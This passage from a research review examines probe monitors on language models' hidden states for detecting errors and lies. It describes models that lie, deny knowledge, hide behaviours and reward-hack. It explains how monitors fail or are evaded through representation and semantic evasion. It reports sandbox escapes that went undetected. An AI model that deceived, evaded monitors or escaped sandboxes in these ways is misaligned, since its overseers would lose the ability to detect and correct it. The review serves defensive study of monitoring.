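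These probes detect misuse in what users write, and Kramár and colleagues didn't test them on partly written replies, so the results apply to a model's confidence only by analogy. The arithmetic of dilution and false alarms is the same whatever the scores measure, but the error rates in the table could be very different for invented facts. The prompts were also hundreds of times longer than most replies. A harmful request is written out in the prompt, whereas a model's doubt about "Hartford" may be easiest to read at a single token and may fade afterwards.

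### Referring uncertain cases to a language model

Pooling leaves some responses close to the threshold, and a monitor need not decide these by itself. A cascade uses two thresholds:

- pooled score at or below τ₁: let it pass
- pooled score at or above τ₂: raise an alarm
- anything in between: ask a language model

Kramár and colleagues combined a rolling attention probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way. The cascade referred about 8% of cases to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix, for the same setting) and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the reduction in Flash calls is better established than the gain in accuracy.

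McKenzie and colleagues used a similar system, which sent the cases nearest the median probe score to a second model and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the second model, sending it 40% of cases gave about the same AUROC as using it alone on every case. Averaging the two scores sometimes helped even when the second model was weaker than the probe, which suggests they make different mistakes.

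A cascade can't correct an error that the probe scores below τ₁, because that case never reaches the language model. This is a serious limitation for factual answers, since the probes at the answer tokens did worst on misconceptions that a model repeats every time, and many of those would score below τ₁. A system could also refer a small random sample of low-scoring answers to the language model to measure how many errors it was missing.

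### Which rule works for correctness?

There is less direct evidence on correctness, and it is less consistent. Kramár and colleagues tried several rules with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The choice of rule hardly matters for short texts like these. Attention and MultiMax both had a median AUROC of 0.94, and rolling attention had 0.93.

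Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, found a small but regular advantage for maxima. Their detector computes a set of features for every token, takes the maximum of each feature over the response, and combines the results:

v(j) = max over t of ReLU(W(j)·h(t))

score = Σ u(j)·v(j)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The detector resembles MultiMax, with a learned weight u(j) for each head. Because each feature can take its maximum at a different token, the detector can combine a hint in the answer with another at the end of the sentence. Across four question sets and three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the detector beat averaging in all twelve combinations, by about 0.015 to 0.021 AUROC on average. On long answers, it led or tied.

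Fujikawa and Sato attribute this advantage to training as well as to the final score. If a feature is active at only one token in 50, averaging divides both its value and the correction it receives from a training error by 50. Taking the maximum passes the whole correction to the highest-scoring token. A probe that averages may therefore also be slow to learn a rare signal.

*HALT* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a detector that uses token probabilities instead of hidden states. Averaging the highest 15% of values worked best. Using one attention head scored 0.6 points lower, averaging all values 1.8 lower and taking the maximum 2.4 lower. Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording, which could explain why the maximum did worst. Averaging a fixed percentage can miss a short error in long text. In the worked example, the top 15% is 150 tokens, of which only five belong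 to the invented date, so the pooled score is −1.8 and there is no alarm. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) instead keeps a set number of top-scoring tokens. Keeping ten would give a score of 1.0, the same as the rolling mean, but the tokens wouldn't have to be adjacent.

### One position, several or the whole program

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, examines whether reading more than one position helps. He had four recent open models write ten programs for each of 1,055 algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 1,140 tasks from BigCodeBench that require software libraries. Automated tests determined whether each program was correct. He kept all programs for the same problem in the same data split, so the final test used only problems absent from the probes' training data.

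The single positions were the first and last tokens of the response and of the code. For pairs, Klassert joined the states of the first and last tokens of either the response or the code into one vector. He classified both kinds of input with decision trees. For whole sequences, he used an LSTM, a recurrent network that read either every state from the start of the code or only the states at the ends of lines. The table gives AUROCs, with the best single position and the best pair for each model.

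| Model and benchmark | First token of response | Best single position | Best pair | All tokens from start of code | Line ends only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, LiveCodeBench | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, LiveCodeBench | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
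| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, BigCodeBench | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BigCodeBench | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The best single position was always the last token of the code or of the response. Adding a second position gained less than 0.01 on LiveCodeBench and made no consistent difference on BigCodeBench. Reading the whole sequence was worse in seven of the eight cases. Reading the tokens at line ends did better than any single position for three models on BigCodeBench, by up to 0.03.

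Klassert also tried keeping only the tokens where Qwen3-Coder was most uncertain about what to write next, since errors might begin there. This lowered the AUROC on LiveCodeBench to 0.88 or less. Keeping the tokens where the model was fairly certain gave 0.90, just below the best single position. For code, then, the hardest tokens to predict don't seem to be the most informative about whether the program works.

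The rest of the program may still contain useful information. The LSTM also read the final state, so in principle it could have matched the single-position probe by ignoring everything else. It often did worse, which suggests that a recurrent network is hard to train on several thousand long sequences. Klassert didn't test averages, maxima or attention pooling for whole programs, so his results are evidence only against combining the tokens with an LSTM.

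A last experiment used a probe on one randomly chosen token per program. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, the probe's AUROC was 0.90 when the token came from the very end of the response, and fell only to 0.82 when it could come from anywhere from the start of the code onward. Klassert takes this to mean that information about correctness is spread over many positions. But information about the problem's difficulty would be spread the same way, and a probe on the first token of the response, before there is any code, already reached 0.86. If most of the score reflects difficulty, every token carries much the same information, and combining them can't help much, whatever the pooling rule. Klassert's data include ten attempts at each problem, so comparing attempts at the same problem could show whether the whole sequence adds information that the last token lacks.

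## Does lying show at the same positions as uncertainty?

Suppose three models all write that the capital of Connecticut is New Haven. The first learned this from bad sources. The second is guessing. The third learned that the capital is Hartford but has a reason to mislead the user.

A confidence monitor is most likely to catch a wrong answer when the model is guessing, because a guessing model's answers vary. Probes at the answer tokens were good at identifying questions that got many different answers, but much worse at detecting wrong answers that a model kept repeating, as a lying model would.

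The third model can look confident too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told three models to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The wrong answer got more than 99% of their combined probability, so judging by token probability, such a lie would look like a very confident answer. A probe at the last prompt token would probably indicate confidence too, because the model can answer the question correctly. A correctness probe at "New Haven" might detect a conflict with "Hartford", but if its training data contained only honest attempts, it had no examples of a model writing something other than its best answer.

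Lie detectors are meant to catch the third case. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) counts a wrong answer as a lie only if the speaker knows the right one. By that definition, a perfect lie detector would not flag the first two answers. Neither kind of monitor would therefore catch the false belief, and detecting it would require checking the answer against an outside source.

### Lies without a false answer

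The "New Haven" lie is easy to study because the false part is a name. Other lies have no single false token. A model selling a used car might truthfully list two scratches but leave out the failing brakes. An exaggeration may depend on the tone of a whole paragraph. A model can also lie about itself by saying "I don't know the capital of Connecticut" when it knows the answer, though the same sentence would be true from a model that had only guessed.

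*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied fabrication and omission in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. GPT-4.1 mini judged which of the uninstructed replies were deceptive. A probe trained on the tokens of those replies identified 92.5% of fabrications and 77% of omissions.

Uninstructed deception was much easier to detect in the reply than at the end of the prompt. Luikham's probe separated deceptive from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.60 at the last prompt token and 0.98 on the reply's tokens. Orgad and colleagues found a much smaller gap for correctness, from 0.74 at the end of the question to 0.85 at the answer, though with other models and tasks. Part of Luikham's gap may come from the labels, because the judge assigned them by reading the reply. A probe on the reply could pick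 up the same wording, but a probe on the prompt could not.

The best directions for steering nevertheless came from the last prompt token. On uninstructed prompts, adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting the omission direction lowered the omission score from 50 to 17. Luikham added these directions at every token, so the result doesn't show that the model decides to deceive at the end of the prompt.

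There is better evidence for instructed lies that the model starts computing the lie before the reply begins. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about the capital of Australia and translated its intermediate states into words. They found candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" at the formatting markers between the question and the reply. Switching off the MLP steps at these markers in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. Blocking the markers' attention to the instruction to lie, or to the subject of the question, also disrupted the lie. Huan and colleagues report no such pattern when the model answered honestly.

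A model can prepare a lie before its first word when the prompt instructs it to lie. When the prompt only creates an incentive to deceive, the model may not settle on deceiving until it is writing, which would also help explain Luikham's low score at the last prompt token.

### Where deception detectors read

Many detectors average a probe's scores over every token in the reply. Others read only the last token or learn how much weight to give each token. Another approach is to ask the model a follow-up question, such as "Was your last response deceptive?", and read its internal state at the yes or no answer.

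Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research developed an influential version of the averaging probe. They paired each true statement with an instruction to be honest and an instruction to be dishonest, then trained the probe on all but the last five tokens of the statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains the omission with the example "The blue whale is the...", which could still end in "largest" or "smallest". Without the ending, the probe can't learn whether the finished statement is true, so it has to learn the intention behind it. A correctness probe at the exact answer tokens, by contrast, reads the words that these probes leave out of training.

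The labels in this method record the instruction, not whether the model lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the rate at which the two agree when half of the trials use each instruction:

agreement = ½·[(1 − d(honest)) + d(deceptive)]

Here d is the share of trials in which the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% of the time when told to deceive, the agreement is 75%, so a quarter of the labels are wrong. In the paper's control, the replies stated nothing that could be true or false, yet probes could still tell the two instructions apart. A high AUROC on data labeled by instruction therefore doesn't by itself show that a probe detects lies.

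Asking the model a follow-up question about its honesty gives the monitor a fixed position to read, so it doesn't have to find the false part of the reply. The model has just processed that question, and its internal state at that position can draw on the whole conversation. But this kind of probe can't flag a lie until the model has finished the reply.

### When the lie is "I do not know"

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test whether detectors work across different kinds of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. In some datasets a prompt tells the model to lie, and in two the lying comes from fine-tuning. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie.

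The benchmark's averaging probe was trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. At an alarm threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests, probes trained on such pairs did little better than chance on most of the datasets. The hardest dataset was the harm-pressure knowledge reports, in which a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On this dataset, the averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

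Al Zami and colleagues found that in this dataset, a reply's wording is a strong clue to whether it is a lie. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using hidden states. They therefore made a separate test from replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were true. A probe can't tell these replies apart by wording, so it has to use information that attention has carried over from the prompt.

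Their detector for this case is close to a confidence probe. Claude Opus wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. The researchers put the same denials after each question and averaged the model's states over the denial's tokens. The detector's direction is the average for answerable questions minus the average for unanswerable ones. The table compares its AUROC on identically worded replies with the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. Gemma's replies shared only their opening sentence, and there were only 34 lies.

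| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The lies and the true denials follow different questions, so the direction may partly reflect the questions' topics. Still, detecting this kind of lie requires a signal of what the model knows, and in at least two models that signal seems to be readable from the words of the denial. Strong knowledge of the answer is reassuring when the model writes "Hartford" but suggests a lie when it writes "I do not know".

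### Same position, different training data

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether more varied training data would help. They added 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, to the benchmark's training data. They then tested several types of probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B, using four of the benchmark's datasets.

The table gives AUROCs for three of the probes, first at a layer one fifth of the way through the model and then at a layer two thirds of the way through. The first probe averages over the reply, and the other two read the last token of a follow-up question whose answer is already filled in as "No".

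| Dataset | Reply average, trained elsewhere | Follow-up, trained elsewhere | Follow-up, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.55 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.40, 0.56 | 0.43, 0.29 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64, 0.31 | 0.47, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.82 |
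| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.42, 0.12 | 0.94, 0.95 |

Across the datasets, the probes trained elsewhere had an average AUROC between 0.41 and 0.48, depending on the type of probe. Individual results varied widely. An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe's scores separated lies from honest answers well, but in the wrong direction. Training on one type of lie at a time didn't solve the problem, because the best type to train on depended on the dataset and the layer. Training on the full mixture never gave the best result.

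The last two columns use the same model and token position. The follow-up probe averaged 0.41 when trained on other data and 0.93 when trained on one half of a dataset and tested on the other half. So that token carries the information needed to separate lies from honest replies within each dataset, and the transferred probe fails because it learned the wrong direction.

A probe trained within one dataset can use anything that correlates with lying there, such as denials of knowledge, so the high scores don't show that the token holds a general signal for lying. The same test on Gemma 2 27B gave scores of 0.61 to 0.92. Gemma 2 didn't generate any of the benchmark's replies, so it was presumably processing another model's lies, which may have made the lies harder to detect.

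*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a similar drop on Liars' Bench with hidden states averaged over the reply. Probes scored 0.99 on instructed lies, the type they were trained on, and 0.67 on new types of lies. Beyond about 560 training transcripts, more data raised the score on instructed lies and slightly lowered the score on new types. A probe using only the text and token probabilities could reach 0.90 on instructed lies.

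### Asking "Did you lie?"

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had models answer questions honestly or falsely, then asked each model whether it had lied. Some prompts told the lying model to confess and others told it to deny lying. The researchers trained a probe on conversations that included the question about lying. Because "No" could follow either a lie or an honest reply, the probe couldn't rely on that word alone.

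They compared this probe with one that averages over the reply, first on prompted lies and then on 13 fine-tuned models that hide a behavior and deny it when asked. One of these models reasons privately that the user is female, uses feminine grammar in a French translation, and then denies having any information about the user's gender. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly.

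| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Yes or no after "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

On lies the model was fine-tuned to tell, the follow-up and averaging probes have equal AUROCs, so the follow-up probe's apparent advantage comes from where its threshold fell rather than from better ranking. When a prompt instead made the model hide the user's gender, the follow-up probe did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 against roughly 0.5 for the averaging probe. The two probes also had different training data, so position may not be the reason.

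Von Klinski and colleagues found a serious weakness in the follow-up method. They had models answer factual questions in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's usual view. In the first test, true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a role-play prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both kinds of answers followed the same role-play prompt. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

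| Training data | Tokens read | Different prompts | Same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | Reply tokens | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Questions followed by "Did you lie?" | The yes or no | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | Last answer token | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements | End-of-turn marker | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| The same, plus chemical symbols and orders to answer wrongly | End-of-turn marker | 0.980 | 0.976 |

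The follow-up probe's drop may occur because the question is addressed to the character, and a character who firmly believes the Earth is flat would consider "the Earth is round" a lie.

Training data explains the results in the table better than reading at the end of the reply does, because the probes in the last two rows both read the marker that ends the model's turn but score differently. In another test, the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one followed it. The older probe scored 0.105 because it had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, while the newer probe scored 1.000. That test closely matches the examples added to the newer probe's training data, so the role-play result is stronger evidence that the new data helped.

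### Last token, average or learned weighting

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares positions more directly by varying the pooling rule while keeping the model and training data the same. It covers deception, high-stakes conversations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives AUROCs for logistic regression and difference-of-averages probes on data unlike the training data.

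| Test set | Logistic, last token | Logistic, mean | Logistic, attention | Difference, last token | Difference, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical replies | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.959 | 0.992 |
| Deception, different replies | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 | 0.669 | 0.654 |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 | 0.687 | 0.737 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 | 0.879 | 0.802 |

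The best position depends on where the two classes differ. In the sycophancy data, the replies follow a template such as "I think 18 - 12 = 5" and differ mainly in the answer at the end, so averaging over tokens dilutes the difference. In one example from the training topics, the attention probe put 38% of its weight on the answer word. On high-stakes conversations, the rules that use every token did better, as McKenzie and colleagues had also found.

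For detecting deception, averaging the token states clearly beat using the last token only with logistic regression. With the difference of averages, the two methods did about equally well on the more realistic set, where honest and deceptive replies differ. The comparison is also biased toward averaging, because Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer with a probe that used averaged states. None of the probes would make a good alarm on the realistic set, since the best one caught only 8% of the deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

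Bajwa and Poesio also mapped a probe's score at each token for two replies with identical words. Only the system prompt differed, describing the assistant as honest in one case and deceptive in the other, so any difference between the two maps must come from the prompt. The maps illustrate how an instruction affects the model's states at later tokens, but a single pair can't establish which tokens usually reveal deception.

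### Errors and lies in one model

No study found so far compares token positions for honest errors and lies in the same model. The closest is by Huan and colleagues, who plotted the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for true answers, honest errors and lies. The errors were generally closer to the true answers than the lies were, and the groups were further apart in deeper layers. However, the study compared layers rather than positions. The lies also came from prompts that called for dishonesty, while the true answers and errors came from honest prompts, so the distance between lies and errors could partly reflect the prompts rather than lying itself.

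## How can a monitor that reads certain positions miss things or be evaded?

A monitor can miss a false answer even when nobody is trying to hide it. Suppose a developer trains a probe on the newline token after short answers such as "Hartford". In use, the model may put the answer in a table or in the middle of a sentence, or stop without writing a newline. Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, can also merge a full stop and a line break into one token. The separate newline token that the probe was trained on may then be missing, even though the reader sees a new line.

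If the monitoring software skips such a reply, it may log the unread answer as safe. If it reads the nearest token instead, the score may be meaningless, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found for probes trained at the end of a statement. The weakness in this design is that it relies on a single position defined by punctuation. Recording "not read" as a separate result would at least show which replies the monitor skipped.

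A monitor can also fail on a new chat format or language if its probe was trained and its threshold set on only one kind of text. For new formats, this is mostly an inference from how probes work, although Lugoloobi and colleagues found that results depend on which formatting marker the probe reads. For new languages, Kyriakou and colleagues measured the problem. The French-trained probes they tested were sometimes badly calibrated on other languages, so an alarm with a threshold set on French could fire much too often or too rarely.

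### When the monitor reads the wrong words

Some replies have no exact answer token. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might write that the state had two capitals until 1875 and that its government now meets in the more northern one. This correctly identifies Hartford without naming it. A monitor that reads only the few words stating the answer would find no such words in this reply.

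Another reply might say that New Haven shared the role until 1875 but that the capital is now Hartford. An extractor could pick "New Haven", and the probe would then score the wrong words. If the extractor finds the right words in a share e of the wrong replies, the monitor catches

e·d + (1 − e)·d′

of them, where d is its detection rate at the right words and d′ its rate elsewhere. Say d is 80% and d′ is 20%. With e at 97%, the monitor catches 78% of the errors, and with e at 70% it catches 62%. The high extraction rates that Orgad and colleagues reported came from trivia replies. The design choice at fault is to trust the extractor without testing it on the replies the monitor will meet, and especially on wrong ones, which may be more muddled.

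In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) measured a detector for made-up details with and without this help. One probe finds the names, dates and other claims in a reply, and another judges whether each is made up. When Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the claims, the judging probe had an AUROC of 0.94. When the system had to find the claims itself, in text from a model they had trained further, it caught 56% of the made-up details, and 85% of its alarms were correct. An AUROC can't be compared directly with a detection rate at one threshold, so we don't know how much worse the system did without help. But a developer who saw only the 0.94 would probably not expect the monitor to miss 44% of the made-up details.

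### When the alarm comes too late

An accurate alarm prevents harm only if

t(read) + t(check) < t(harm)

Here t(read) is when the model writes the token that the monitor reads, t(check) is the time needed to score it and consult any second checker, and t(harm) is when someone or something acts on the text. Suppose an agent takes two seconds to write a command that deletes a folder, then spends another ten explaining itself. If the software runs the command immediately, a monitor that reads the end of the reply does so ten seconds too late.

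The system is vulnerable if the software can act before the monitor has read the position it monitors. Moving the probe to an earlier position is one remedy, but it may make the probe less accurate. The developer could instead show ordinary text immediately and hold back only irreversible actions until the monitor has read that position. Tests that use only prompts, like those by Kramár and colleagues, don't measure this delay.

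### When the monitor's score becomes a training signal

A developer with a working monitor has a strong reason to train on its score, because checking facts is expensive. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards with probes for 300 training steps, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064.

Suppose the model's reward is

R = helpfulness − λ·s

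where s is a probe's score for made-up details and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can lower s by making up fewer details, which is the aim. It can also write made-up details that the probe misjudges, or change its hidden states so that the probe no longer responds to them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) calls these last two semantic evasion and representation evasion.

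In a simple case of representation evasion, a model's state has two numbers and a probe reads only the first. True details are at (1, 1) and made-up ones at (3, 1), so the probe scores them 1 and 3. If training moves the made-up details to (1, 3), the probe scores both kinds as 1, but a new probe that reads the second number would still tell them apart.

The paper studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first exploited the probe's existing errors and later also learned to evade the probe by shifting its states. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and performance fell below that of a model that didn't hack. The model learned this representation evasion from the penalty's effect on its reward, without any direct information about how the probe worked.

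Other studies had better results. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a study in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even though its score was used in training, provided that no gradient passed through it. Such a gradient would specify exactly how to change the model's states to lower the score. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes work by Cundy and Gleave in which training with a lie detector produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Blocking the gradient therefore seems to help in some cases, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe will stay reliable.

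### Goodfire's probes as rewards

Prasad and colleagues added a stronger safeguard by having their reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore change its score only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own states. This prevents representation evasion during training, but the model can still learn to write text that the probes misjudge.

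The experiment used Gemma 3 12B and prompts that call for many facts. When the detector flagged a detail, the model kept, retracted or corrected it in a separate context. Two further probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward multiplied that score by ratings for readability and staying on topic, which made it harder to earn a high reward with odd text.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer made-up details than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the model itself making up less. Another 35 came from inserting corrections as the model wrote, which made the rest of the reply more accurate, and 13 came from repairing the flagged details. The untrained model with the same monitor and inserted corrections already made up about 31% fewer details, so roughly half of the gain didn't require training on the probes.

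To check that the reward probes were still valid, Prasad and colleagues had the trained model write 32 candidate corrections for each flagged detail and used the probes to choose among them. They did this once with the probes reading the original model's states and once with the probes reading the trained model's. Gemini judged the chosen corrections and retractions successful about equally often in both cases, which suggests that the trained model hadn't moved the signal away from the probes. They made this comparison for only one training run.

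They also checked whether the model had found an easier way to satisfy the probes. It made 63.4 factual claims per reply, against 63.6 before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose its replies 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though accuracy on MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

The experiment doesn't test whether a detector still works after a model is trained directly against it, because the reward probes judged corrections and the probes that detect made-up details never supplied a reward. A second limitation is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final replies, using the same prompts and tools. If the probes had learned Gemini's mistakes, the model could have learned to exploit them, and Gemini's grades might not have revealed it. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand, which reduces this risk.

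The researchers consider it plausible that more training would eventually lead to evasion. Goodfire's web page about the work, *Features as Rewards*, calls the evidence "only a first data point". Critics are more worried. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats a common warning that optimising against a tool for reading models eventually degrades it, but leaves open whether Goodfire's broader approach avoids this. The single check, after 360 steps, can't show what longer training would do.

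### Deliberate evasion

Attackers can also adapt to a monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes for Gemini did not significantly reduce the success of such attackers, and they cite work arguing that preventing these attacks may be impossible.

Models are becoming harder to oversee by other means. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI's researchers expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

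A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its reasoning, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also describes tests in several simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off got past the restrictions without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, excluding runs in which it refused. The figure for earlier models was under 15%. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, and it caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

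AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. It also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI tested monitors that read actions or written reasoning. The results strengthen the case for reading hidden states, which a model computes whether or not it writes down its reasoning, but they don't show how well this works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

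Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read internal activity more urgent. Anthropic already runs some in production, using tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team likewise doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A linear probe at one position is simpler, but there is little reason to trust it more, because deception probes transfer badly to new kinds of lies.

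### Which defences have evidence behind them?

| Defence | What researchers have tested | What is only argued for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading several positions | Some such probes resist evasion better during training | Protection when one position is missing |
| Preferring positions the model uses | Which positions affect stated confidence | That these positions are harder to evade |
| Keeping some monitors out of training | Detection after training on related probes | Protection over long training |
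| Varied training data | Better detection of misuse and lies | Protection against unforeseen formats |
| A second checker | Fewer errors on misuse and high-stakes conversations | Protection against errors that both checkers share |
| Regular retesting | Training can move a probe's direction | That a testing routine would catch failures in time |

A monitor that reads the whole reply doesn't fail just because a newline is missing, and it may also be harder to evade. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* recounts experiments by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade standard linear probes, while probes that used attention or took a maximum over tokens were more robust. This is probably because a model has to hide the signal at every informative token to lower a maximum. But reading more positions creates more chances of a false alarm, and it won't help with a misconception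 that looks like confident recall at all of them.

A monitor may be harder to evade if it reads positions that the model uses, because changing the information there should make the model perform worse. Training could presumably alter an unused copy, such as the one just after Gemma's newline, without this effect. But a model that can get the information by other routes, as Gemma can, might stop relying on the position that the monitor reads. A probe at a used position may also read features that the model ignores. Monitoring used positions is a plausible defence, but it has not yet been tested.

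Leaving a monitor's score out of the reward does not fully keep the monitor out of training. Developers still select for whatever it misses if they discard every reply it flags and train on the rest, or if they keep choosing the version of the model that triggers the fewest alarms. Text about monitors in the training data can matter too. A research digest, *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, lists a finding that models evaded monitors of their written reasoning after training on data that described such monitors. This finding does not establish whether the same happens with probes on hidden states.

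There is more direct evidence that varied training data helps. Adding long prompts eliminated most of the misses on long attacks in Kramár and colleagues' tests, and more varied examples made one lie detector much better at handling role-play. But including a format in training doesn't ensure good results on it. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected was trained on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, yet it missed 26% of such attacks in testing, compared with 9% of short attacks.

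A second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. On harmful requests that another model had disguised, the same probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. If their errors were independent and either one could raise an alarm, about 9% of the requests would escape both. If Flash missed only requests that the probe also missed, 21% would escape, no better than with Flash alone. This arithmetic doesn't apply to a cascade, which uses the second checker only on some cases.

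The second checker also needs protection from training, which can teach the model to evade it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a large language model judged the replies in some runs. The hacks it missed were more likely to include explanations and other apparent justification, and these features became more common under its supervision.

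Retesting matters because even training that ignores the monitor can make it out of date. According to *Honesty Is a Race*, Nabi (2026) found that a common form of reinforcement learning rotated a probe's direction, although a probe refitted afterwards was as accurate as before. When an old probe starts to fail, developers can narrow down the cause by running it on the original model as that model reads the new text, and by fitting a new probe to the trained model:

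| Old probe on the original model | New probe on the trained model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Training moved the signal to another direction |
| Fails | Works | The new text misleads the old probe |
| Fails | Fails | A probe of this kind can't read the signal at that position |

The comparison requires fresh labels, preferably from a source that didn't label the original training data. It would make sense to repeat it for each new model version, chat format or language.

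Developers may also be too close to their own monitors to test them well. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use of a model, would detect serious misbehavior, and can be trusted. The last check matters because companies often build monitors from their own internal models, which could share the weaknesses of the models they watch. The proposal concerns agents that act against their developers' wishes, not factual errors. A first pilot with OpenAI has been announced.
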